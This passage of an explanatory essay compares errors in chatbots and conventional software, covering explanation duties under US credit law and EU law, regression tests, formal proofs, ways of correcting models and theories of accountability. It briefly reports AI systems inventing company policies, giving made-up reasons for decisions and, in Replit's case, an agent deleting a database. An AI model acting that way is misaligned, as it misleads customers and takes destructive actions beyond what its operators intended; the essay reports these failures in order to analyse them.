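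Even a small gap in accuracy between a complex model and a simpler, interpretable one can matter to a company that makes many decisions, and a ranking does not show how large the gap is. If a complex fraud model is right about 94% of a million claims and a simple one about 93%, the simple one makes about 10,000 more mistakes. In some of those extra mistakes, the company would refuse honest customers, who might prefer the more accurate model to the better explanation. The size of the gap depends on the data, so a company has to train both kinds of model to measure it. Rudin suggests that the law could require any company selling a complex model to report how accurate an interpretable one would be.

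Other objections to Rudin's proposal are that a good interpretable model can take more skill to build, and that publishing fraud rules helps fraudsters avoid them. The second objection also applies to coded rules and to any useful explanation. The proposal has no obvious application to support chatbots, because nobody has built a readable model that can hold an open conversation. A deployer can still follow it in part by letting the chatbot talk while a readable rule decides on refunds.

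### What US law requires

US lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to ask for them. Under the regulation, quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, citing only internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

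The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, gives the official interpretation in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender normally has 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons it gives must be factors it actually scored, and they must include every principal one. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even when its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

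The rule requires the lender to disclose the causes of a decision but largely does not require it to justify the decision. It also does not specify how to rank those causes. The CFPB accepts two baselines for choosing which reasons to give: applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and all applicants.

| | Payment history | Length of residence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 10 | 40 |
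| Average of those just passing | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 50 | 25 | 75 |

The applicant falls 8 points short of those who just passed on payment history and 12 points short on residence, so residence is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 20 and 15, so payment history is the main reason. Either answer complies with the rule. A plain scorecard therefore has the same baseline problem as SHAP, though a lender could avoid it by giving the applicant the scorecard.

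The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt directly with learned models, taking the position that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a decision. A footnote added that explanations produced afterwards only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. A 2023 circular warned lenders against relying on the bureau's sample checklist when the true reason was not on it.

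The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau believed that even lawful guidance should return only if it was needed to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal removed the bureau's advice about algorithms, but lenders must still give reasons because the statute and the regulation require it. Under an appendix to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender still does not comply by ticking the closest reason on the form if it actually used a different one.

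The July 2026 changes to Regulation B did not remove the duty to give reasons. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists the removal of all references to disparate impact, a narrower rule against discouraging applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another, which was the objection to Earnest's use of college default rates. Lenders must still disclose such a factor if it was a principal reason for a refusal, but applicants may now find it harder to challenge its use under federal law, although courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the statute.

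When Earnest settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General, two months after the circulars were withdrawn, the Attorney General alleged that employees who refused an applicant had to choose the reasons for the notice from a menu fixed in the code. At various times the menu lacked the educational factors that the models scored, so employees chose other reasons. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When it failed to produce one, an employee had to explain why the lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into that model. The missing menu entries were a fault in conventional software, and such a fault could make a notice false even when the lender used a scorecard that was easy to read.

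### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions whether the program is a scorecard or a learned model. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

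The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her credit inadequate. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

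An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to receive the formula, her data, the value given to each factor and the ranges that earned each value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. Even when the calculation is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how to contest the result.

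For a credit profile, the judges suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The ruling does not settle which counterfactual a company should give when several are true, but its purpose offers some guidance. In the refund example, an explanation that mentions only the number of claims would not help a customer contest the mistyped address. With only one more sentence, the company could name both signals and say that changing either would have reversed the refusal.

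The judges also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the score it had disclosed differed from the one that led to the refusal. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. It cannot rely on a general exemption for trade secrets.

A company that scores customers may owe them the explanation even if another company makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

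According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness, but applies only where EU law does not already provide it. It may therefore be used mainly when an employee makes the decision with the help of a score, because such decisions can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

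artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's start date as 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 left the general date unchanged. But it postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The European Union's stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponed rules include the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that provision. In December 2026 the right is therefore formally in force, but a lender could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring. Until the end of 2027, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

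The AI Act also treats the two kinds of software differently. Under its definition, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate an output. A scorecard whose points people set by hand probably falls outside this definition, so Article 86 would not cover it even if it affected the applicant exactly as an AI system would.

### Whether these rights reach a chatbot's answer

These rights cover decisions about a person, so they seldom cover a general statement from a chatbot.

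| Event | US notice rules | GDPR right to an explanation | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned score alone leads to a credit refusal | Apply | Applies | Adds little to the GDPR |
| An employee refuses credit after considering a learned score | Apply | Applies if the score weighed strongly | Applies, subject to the dispute over its start |
| A fraud score leads to a refund refusal | Usually do not apply | Applies if the effect on the customer is significant enough | Probably does not apply |
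| A chatbot misstates the returns policy | Do not apply | Does not normally apply | Does not apply |

Refunds are a borderline case. Refusing one isn't normally a credit decision, so Regulation B does not cover it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, can require a notice if a company relies on an outside consumer report. A shop that uses only its own sales records would usually not have to send one. Under the GDPR, the answer depends on whether losing the refund significantly affects the customer. The Austrian dispute involved only €10 a month, but the judges did not have to decide whether such an effect was large enough. The AI Act's entry for credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

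A chatbot's reply to a question about credit can also count as a credit decision. The CFPB treats an enquiry about whether someone would qualify for a loan as an application if the lender evaluates the person's information, decides not to approve the request and tells them so. A chatbot may therefore trigger the duty to give reasons if it looks up a customer's records and replies that the bank would refuse them a loan. If the chatbot made up the refusal, it is less clear that the lender decided anything.

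The same duty creates a risk when customers ask a chatbot to explain a refusal that came from a scoring model. The chatbot may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the score, just as language models give unreliable accounts of their own errors. A lender can reduce this risk by storing the reasons when it makes the decision and having code insert them into the reply, so the language model does not have to supply them.

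When a chatbot invents a returns policy, the law gives the customer little help in getting an explanation. EU customers can ask for the personal data in the company's record of the chat, which may help them prove what the bot wrote. Since August 2026, the AI Act's transparency rules have also covered systems that interact directly with people, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). Those rules concern telling people that they are dealing with AI, not explaining its answers. A customer who returned a jacket on day 45 because a bot wrote that they had 60 days needs to know the actual policy and whether the shop will honour the bot's answer. Learning why the model produced that number would be of little use to them.

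## Correcting an error and checking that it stays corrected

Whether or not a company explains a wrong answer, it has to avoid repeating the error with the next customer. Programmers have a standard procedure for this in conventional software. In the refund code that refuses returns on day 30, the programmer changes "fewer than 30 days" to "30 days or fewer". They also write a regression test, a short program that submits a return on day 30 and checks that the code approves it.

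The test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. If it passes on both, it doesn't detect the bug. The programmer then runs all the older tests to see whether the change has broken anything else, a colleague reviews the change, and the company releases it. The new test runs before every later release, so the company will notice if someone brings the bug back.

### How often conventional fixes fail

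Kane's essay treats it as a strength of conventional software that a fixed bug stays fixed. The test largely justifies this claim for returns on day 30. But a fix can be incomplete, or can break something that no test covers. The shop's website might have its own copy of the rule and still tell customers on day 30 that they are too late. The same comparison might decide when a price guarantee ends, so the guarantee would now last a day too long.

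Such mistakes are common in complex code. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs that had reached users of Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and affected users. Of the fixes for concurrency bugs, which include race conditions like the one behind the Cursor logouts, 39% were wrong. Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

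In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (2010), Gu, Barr and colleagues counted differently and found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three open-source projects. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes chains of bad fixes, in which a change repaired one regression but introduced the next.

Operating systems are harder to repair than refund forms, so these rates may be too high for ordinary business software. Even so, Kane's belief is too broad. A fixed bug tends to stay fixed in the cases that a repeatable test covers, as long as people keep running the test.

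### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible 100-byte inputs, so no company can try them all. A formal proof about the code can cover every input at once, and a separate program checks each step of the proof.

Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that it and its partner Theorem had produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, Anthropic restated what these tests check as mathematical properties of the compiled programs. The work took a few weeks, with Claude writing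 the proofs and the proof checker Rocq verifying them.

Unlike any fuzz test, the proofs establish that, from 239 starting points, the programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to OpenNET's news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

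The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of one type of processor, running Linux and a program that does one thing at a time. It does not cover faulty hardware or race conditions between parallel operations. It also does not establish that the output is right. A currency conversion library with this kind of proof could still use the wrong exchange rate.

A stronger proof needs a fuller specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes proofs by Google DeepMind's agents about security properties, such as authentication, of the messaging app Signal's code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because a checker verifies them. But people still have to trust the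 roughly 26,000 lines that state what Signal must do and how the processor behaves.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, explain two ways a valid proof can mislead in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). One is that it may describe the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how a database called Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the method. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Anthropic's library proofs largely avoid this problem because they concern the compiled program.

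A proof may also establish the wrong statement. In one experiment, researchers gave an AI tool the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The tool's formal version required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version can be proved even though the original claim is false. The refund code carries a simpler version of this risk. If the specification also contains the mistaken condition "fewer than 30 days", a proof will confirm that the code meets the specification, even though the code wrongly refuses a return on day 30.

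### How much a clean test run shows

A proof could show that the ordinary code running a language model never crashes, but "never invents a policy" has no definition that a proof checker could use. Companies therefore have to test samples of the model's replies instead.

Suppose a deployer changes something, runs n test conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is the solution of

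(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 clean conversations it is 0.3%, so the test has not ruled out 3,000 errors in a million conversations. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. To bring the bound down to 10 errors in a million, the deployer needs 300,000 clean conversations. One failure among the 1,000 raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

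The formula also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Testing the system on a thousand tidy questions written by staff gives little evidence of how it will handle a customer who types three problems into one message, and repeating the same question a thousand times tests only that question.

The day-30 test doesn't need this arithmetic, because the refund code gives the same result for the same order every time and a programmer can see that every product goes through the same comparison. When the code changes, programmers can often see which parts the change could affect. This is much harder with a learned model. Strictly speaking, after a change to the prompt or the weights, earlier clean conversations are evidence only about the previous version, and the count starts again from zero.

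### Corrections from cheapest to deepest

A deployer whose chatbot wrongly offers 60 days for returns can correct the error in several ways, which differ in cost and in how much of the system they affect.

| Correction | Who can make it | What it affects | What it may break | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the source document | The deployer's editors | Answers that draw on that page | Other answers from the same page | The search returns the new text for many wordings of the question |
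| Change the system prompt | The deployer | Every conversation | Behaviour that depended on the old wording | Repeated runs of the failed case and of a fixed set of other cases |
| Add a filter | The deployer or the developer | Every reply the filter examines | Good replies that it blocks | Counts of missed errors and false alarms |
| Move the decision into coded rules | The deployer's programmers | That decision only | Cases the rule did not foresee | Ordinary tests, or a proof |
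| Fine-tune or edit the weights | The developer, or a deployer with access to the weights or a fine-tuning service | Potentially every reply | Unrelated knowledge and skills | Tests of the corrected fact, its consequences and unrelated abilities |
| Retrain the model | The developer | Every reply, for every deployer that uses it | Anything | A full evaluation |
| Change to another model | The deployer, or the provider when it retires the old one | Every reply | Prompts and filters that suited the old model | A case-by-case comparison with many runs |

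If a page is wrong, the obvious first step is to edit it, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The correction works only if the search finds the page and the model uses it. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of updating what a model knows, using 283 recent findings about cancer treatments and five small models. Keyword search improved answers by only 11 percentage points. The right evidence was among the top three results only about 40% of the time, and the models often used the results poorly. Putting the correct evidence directly into the prompt raised scores by roughly 20 to 50 points. So after correcting a page, an editor should also check what the search returns.

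A system prompt reaches every conversation, which is convenient but risky. Anthropic found this out when a limit on reply length made its coding agent worse. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) at IBM measured both the benefit and the risk. They revised the prompts of the company's CUGA agent after automated checks found problems such as examples that contradicted the instructions, and compared the results on 204 tasks.

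| Model | Tasks still solved | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 12 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium | 74 | 8 | 2 |

The revision helped all three models, but with Llama the agent lost one task for every three it gained. Some of these gains and losses may be due to chance, because agents vary from run to run. All three models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to changes in wording.

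A filter can be added to catch the model's errors before the customer sees them, without changing the model's behaviour. When errors are rare, even a good filter can block more good replies than bad ones. Suppose 1% of replies contain an invented policy, and the filter catches 90% of those but also blocks 5% of the good replies. In 100,000 replies, it catches 900 of the 1,000 with invented policies and blocks 4,950 of the 99,000 good ones. About 85% of the blocked replies are therefore fine, and the deployer has to have someone review what was blocked or leave those customers without an answer. Making the filter less strict reduces the false alarms but lets more invented policies through.

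### Automated repair of agents

Software can now propose some of these corrections itself. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, a tool for agents that people assemble from ready-made blocks, such as a model call, a document search or a piece of code.

FlowFixer uses a language model to write down what each block should have done, in a form that a program can check. In one example, an agent planning a summer trip to Iceland suggested activities unsuitable for summer and left out hotels. FlowFixer inferred that the block dividing up the request should have kept the season and included accommodation. It found that the block had done neither, identified its prompt as the cause and wrote a new one. FlowFixer checks each proposed repair without running it, then runs the repaired agent on the original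 input.

FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of 443 failures from three popular platforms, while six other tools repaired between 43.7% and 59.4%. Of FlowFixer's repairs, 47% were in blocks containing a model or an agent, and the rest were in code, document search, control logic and connections to tools. This fits Islam and colleagues' earlier finding that many of an agent's bugs lie outside the model.

However, the success rate is based on weak evidence that the errors were corrected. FlowFixer accepts a repair once the agent succeeds on the input that failed before, but a single success may be luck. Ma and colleagues repeated the whole repair process three times and averaged the results, which makes the overall rate less variable but doesn't show that any particular repair is reliable. They also report no tests of whether the repairs made other requests fail. FlowFixer rejects changes that look too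 large or appear to conflict with other blocks, but a programmer would normally run the older tests as well.

### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It can bring large improvements, as it did for T-Tech's support agent. Model editing has a narrower aim and is the closest equivalent to changing one line of code. It alters selected weights, or attaches a small extra memory, so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question.

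An edited model may answer the exact question correctly but still fail to use the fact anywhere else. *MedKIT* tests this with several versions of each question. If the new finding is that treatment A works less well than treatment B, the researchers ask for the comparison directly, then in other words, then with the treatments swapped. Finally, they ask for an open-ended comparison and a treatment recommendation. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for three approaches.

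| Question | MEMOIR, an editing method with added memory | Further training, average of three methods | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original comparison | +60 | +49 | +11 |
| Reworded | +51 | +36 | About 0 |
| Treatments swapped | +14 | +19 | About 0 |
| Open-ended comparison | −1 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Recommendation | −2 | About 0 | About 0 |

Similarly, a shop's chatbot might correctly answer "30 days" when asked about the returns period, but tell a customer who bought shoes five weeks ago that they can return them. Repeating only the original question would not reveal this error.

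Thede and colleagues also found that earlier corrections weakened as they made more. MEMOIR raised scores by 48 points just after an update, but 32 of those points were gone when the researchers retested earlier updates. Further training also lost 20 to 30 points on older facts. One training method reduced this loss by mixing old examples with new ones. In conventional code, later fixes can undo earlier ones, but two fixes to unrelated parts of a program usually don't interfere.

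The damage can extend well beyond the corrected facts. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, two methods that rewrite weights directly, harmed the models' general abilities and their answers about neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit also lowered the average score on the questions it was supposed to correct. Correcting the models through further training did less harm, lowering measures of general ability and behaviour by about 3.5% to 5.6%.

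These results come from models with 4 to 8 billion weights, and editing methods are improving. *FisherEdit* (2026) presents a method that penalises changes to weights that matter for other tasks. As the number of edits rose from 200 to 1,000, the edited model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose by only 2.6%, and its performance on six general tests stayed stable. AlphaEdit again caused noticeable losses on some of those tests. The side effects depend heavily on the method, but even a method that does little damage may fail to make the new fact usable.

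Researchers disagree about how serious that second problem is. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that the usual benchmarks have exaggerated success because they neglect negative cases, in which the new answer should not appear. A model edited to say "30 days" about returns could pass a test on returns even if it now said "30 days" about deliveries too. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It applied several older methods to recent models in ordinary chat and found that the edits carried over to new situations in unexpected ways.

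They also suggest why this so often fails. Many sets of weights would produce the desired answer to the edited question but differ in their answers to other questions, and the edit does not determine which set the method will find. When a programmer changes "fewer than 30" to "30 or fewer", by contrast, the new text determines the result for every date.

### Changing the model

Retraining a model from an early stage is so expensive that developers usually combine many corrections in the next version. A correction can therefore take months, and a version already in training may miss it, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblins. Deployers receive the retrained version as a new model, and they may have to use it because providers retire old models on a published schedule.

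Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, examined how such a change affects individual questions. They put each of 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times per model, with the same settings. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the difference was statistically significant and the success rate had moved by at least 20 percentage points. When they randomly shuffled the results between the two models being compared, the procedure found essentially no reliable differences.

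| Change of model | Test | Average score, percentage points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
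| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every change of model made the answers to some questions reliably better and the answers to others reliably worse, even when the average score rose. A deployer checking only the average would have accepted GPT-5.5 on all three tests and might have lost correct answers its customers relied on. The shares of questions affected would probably be lower for routine customer questions, since Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither almost always right nor almost always wrong.

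The drop in instruction following with GPT-5.6 Sol was almost entirely due to exact formatting. It shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 under a looser scoring rule that ignored small differences in layout. A customer reading a chat may not notice an extra line or symbol, but a program that expects only an order number may reject the reply.

Asking each question once is a poor way to find these regressions. Across all their comparisons, including one straight from GPT-5.4 to Sol, Xu and Wu found 202 cases in which answers to a question had become reliably worse. When they compared one random reply from each model, only 87 of these cases went from right to wrong. Another 88 did so with no reliable decline in the full data. A deployer that tested each case once would therefore miss more than half of the real regressions, and about half of the regressions it flagged would be doubtful or false.

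Losses can be much larger when a prompt suits one model better than another. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search, a task similar to choosing help pages for a chatbot. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini with no change to the prompt, it got wrong 28.0% of the judgements that the older model had got right.

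If deployers could predict which answers an update will make worse, they could test those first. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single measure that predicts this for every kind of task. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the old and new models' probabilities worked better for code and harder mathematics. A deployer can still save its own past failures and rerun them many times before each change. Running 200 failures 50 times each takes 10,000 conversations for every model the deployer considers.

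### Moving the decision into code

When a decision must not go wrong, a deployer can have ordinary code make it instead of the model. The shop might let its model send the refund tool only an order number. The tool's code then looks up the delivery date and the price, applies the 30-day rule and refunds no more than the customer paid. The tool cannot issue a larger refund or extend the deadline, whatever the model outputs.

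Programmers can test this limit like any other code, or even prove it correct, because it holds whatever text the model produces. It also still applies after a new prompt, fine-tuning or a change of model. A customer may still persuade the chatbot to promise a discount, but the chatbot can't apply it.

Companies that sell agents have built this approach into their products. Salesforce, whose Agentforce product handles customer service for other businesses, offers Agent Script, a language that combines coded conditions with written instructions to a model. A deployer can use it, for example, to keep a refund tool unavailable until the customer has passed an identity check. The model still interprets messages and writes the replies, but code controls the order of the critical steps.

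This makes the system somewhat less flexible. Suppose a parcel sits with a neighbour for a week, and the customer asks to return it on day 33. An employee might well agree, and so might a model with discretion, but the code will reject the request unless a programmer has foreseen the case or the code refers it to a person. Each exception needs another rule, and rules can conflict. Changing the policy also requires a programmer and a new release, whereas an editor could have rewritten a paragraph.

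A rule written in code may also depend on facts that the model has to supply. If the shop pays return postage only for faulty goods, the model may have to decide whether "the zip sticks sometimes" describes a fault. If it decides wrongly, the code makes the wrong party pay the postage, even though the rule is correct. A refund deadline set in code also doesn't stop the model from wrongly telling customers that they have 60 days. To prevent that, the code has to insert the deadline into the reply, or a filter has to check the deadline that the model writes.

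Scripting the whole conversation would close some of these gaps, but it can make the service worse. In T-Tech's trial, the older bot with fixed procedures made more errors than the trained model. That result supports letting a model interpret what customers write, but not letting it set refund amounts, because the T-Tech agent had only read-only tools and could not have issued a refund.

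## Who has to answer for an error

A company can correct an error without anyone having to answer for it. The shop whose chatbot offered 60 days for returns might fix the prompt the same afternoon. Customers who relied on the answer may still want to know how the error happened, whether anyone had tested the chatbot on returns, and whether the people who put it online will face any consequences.

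### Accountability, responsibility and liability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government, Bovens compares the word "accountability" in political use to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

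Suppose a consumer protection agency orders the shop to account for the 60-day answers. The shop hands over the conversations and explains why it let the chatbot's answers go out unchecked. The agency asks what testing the shop did, decides that it was careless and fines it. All of Bovens's elements are present. If the shop had only published the conversations on its website, it would have been transparent, but no particular body would have had to read them or been able to demand more. Transparency gives a forum information but doesn't replace the forum.

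The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they don't have to come from the forum. An ombudsman often has no power to punish but can expose a failure and leave others to act on it. Bovens insists that some consequence be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

Cursor was held to account in this informal way after its bot invented a login policy. Michael Truell explained the bot's email on Reddit, where users could question him, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. But he didn't explain why the bot had invented the policy, and nobody could require him to.

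Responsibility is a broader idea that can mean having caused something, having a duty to look after it, or deserving blame for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to honour a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse the two, though each can exist without the other. The shop might have to pay a customer even if nobody there was to blame, and an engineer might deserve blame for an error that cost nobody any money.

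### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, writing about conventional software, warned that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisited those barriers for machine learning.

The problem of "many hands" is that it is hard to blame anyone when a lot of people contributed to an outcome. Programmers, designers, testers and managers all shape a conventional program, and each can truthfully say they did not cause the whole failure. A learned model also involves the people who collected its training data, those who rated its replies and any company that adapted it later. Many of them work for different organisations and have never heard of one another.

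Developers avoid responsibility for software errors by calling them "bugs" and presenting them as unavoidable. Large programs always contain some bugs, but many particular bugs are avoidable. With learned models, statistics can serve as a similar excuse. If a chatbot gives wrong answers 1% of the time, any single wrong answer can look like bad luck, but the company chose to put a system with that error rate in front of customers, or chose not to measure the rate.

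Companies and their staff can also blame the computer as if it were a person. A clerk who tells a customer that "the system won't allow it" does this with ordinary software. Chatbots make it easier because they write in the first person. When Replit's agent described the deleted database as a failure "on my part", it sounded like an admission, but the agent had nothing to lose by making it, and the company had decided what the agent could access.

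Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim an owner's rights over their software but disclaim the duties. Thimbleby points out in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that all software, including AI, comes with terms in which the manufacturer declines responsibility for it. A deployer that rents a model may therefore have no contractual right to an explanation from the company best able to give one.

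### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a deeper problem than any of these. His argument has roughly this form:

1. It is only fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does if they could know how it would behave and control it.
2. The manufacturer and operator of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, fully predict or control its behaviour.
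3. Nobody else had the necessary knowledge and control, and the machine itself is not a suitable target for blame.
4. So for some of the harm these machines do, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

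The usual objection to the first premise is that it asks for too much, because foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for blame. A driver who reads messages at the wheel doesn't know whether the car will hit anyone, or whom, but is still to blame if it does. A deployer whose tests show invented policies in 1% of replies should expect about 1,000 in every 100,000, even though it can't predict which ones. The objection is weaker for kinds of failure that nobody has seen before. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen that rewarding a nerdy style would make its models mention goblins so often.

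The second premise is true of the model's exact words, but a deployer controls much of what those words can do. If coded rules cap refunds at the purchase price, no reply from the model can cost the shop more than that. Conventional software can also behave unpredictably. The programmers who wrote Cursor's login code did not predict that a race condition would log out people on slow connections, yet we still expect someone to answer for such bugs. The difference in predictability is one of degree, although it can be large.

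Critics of the third premise reply that an organisation can be responsible even when no single employee knew enough. Bovens's actor can also be an organisation. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that technology does not make a responsibility gap inevitable, because people decide which duties to attach to making and running a machine. A law that assigns those duties to the deployer closes much of the gap, but the company may then pay the fine and carry on without any person having to explain anything.

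Matthias also overlooks the earlier decision to use an unpredictable system for this task, with these tools and this amount of testing. That decision was predictable and under human control. The person who made it can be asked why a chatbot was suitable for questions about refunds, what alternatives the company considered, and how it would have noticed errors.

If a company tested its chatbot carefully, limited what it could do and still had one strange failure in a million conversations, blaming someone for that failure might be unfair. In a 2021 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the supposed responsibility gap into several, separating gaps in blame from gaps in public accountability. On this view, the company might deserve no blame but still owe an explanation, which it could give without knowing why the model produced the words it did.

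### When blame falls on the nearest person

In practice, somebody usually gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the errors of an automated system they only partly controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

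Customer service has many such positions. Suppose a chatbot proposes refunds and an employee must approve them at a target rate of 200 an hour. That leaves 18 seconds for each one, barely enough time to open the order. If a fraudulent refund goes through, the employee will be on record as having approved it. The company can then say that a person was in control, although its target left too little time for anyone to check the refunds.

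An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that Elish's idea overlooks how the same employees also prevent most failures by quietly correcting the system's mistakes, while the company credits the AI for the resulting reliability. If so, a company that measures its chatbot's accuracy after staff have corrected its answers may conclude that it no longer needs the staff.

### The Post Office and Horizon

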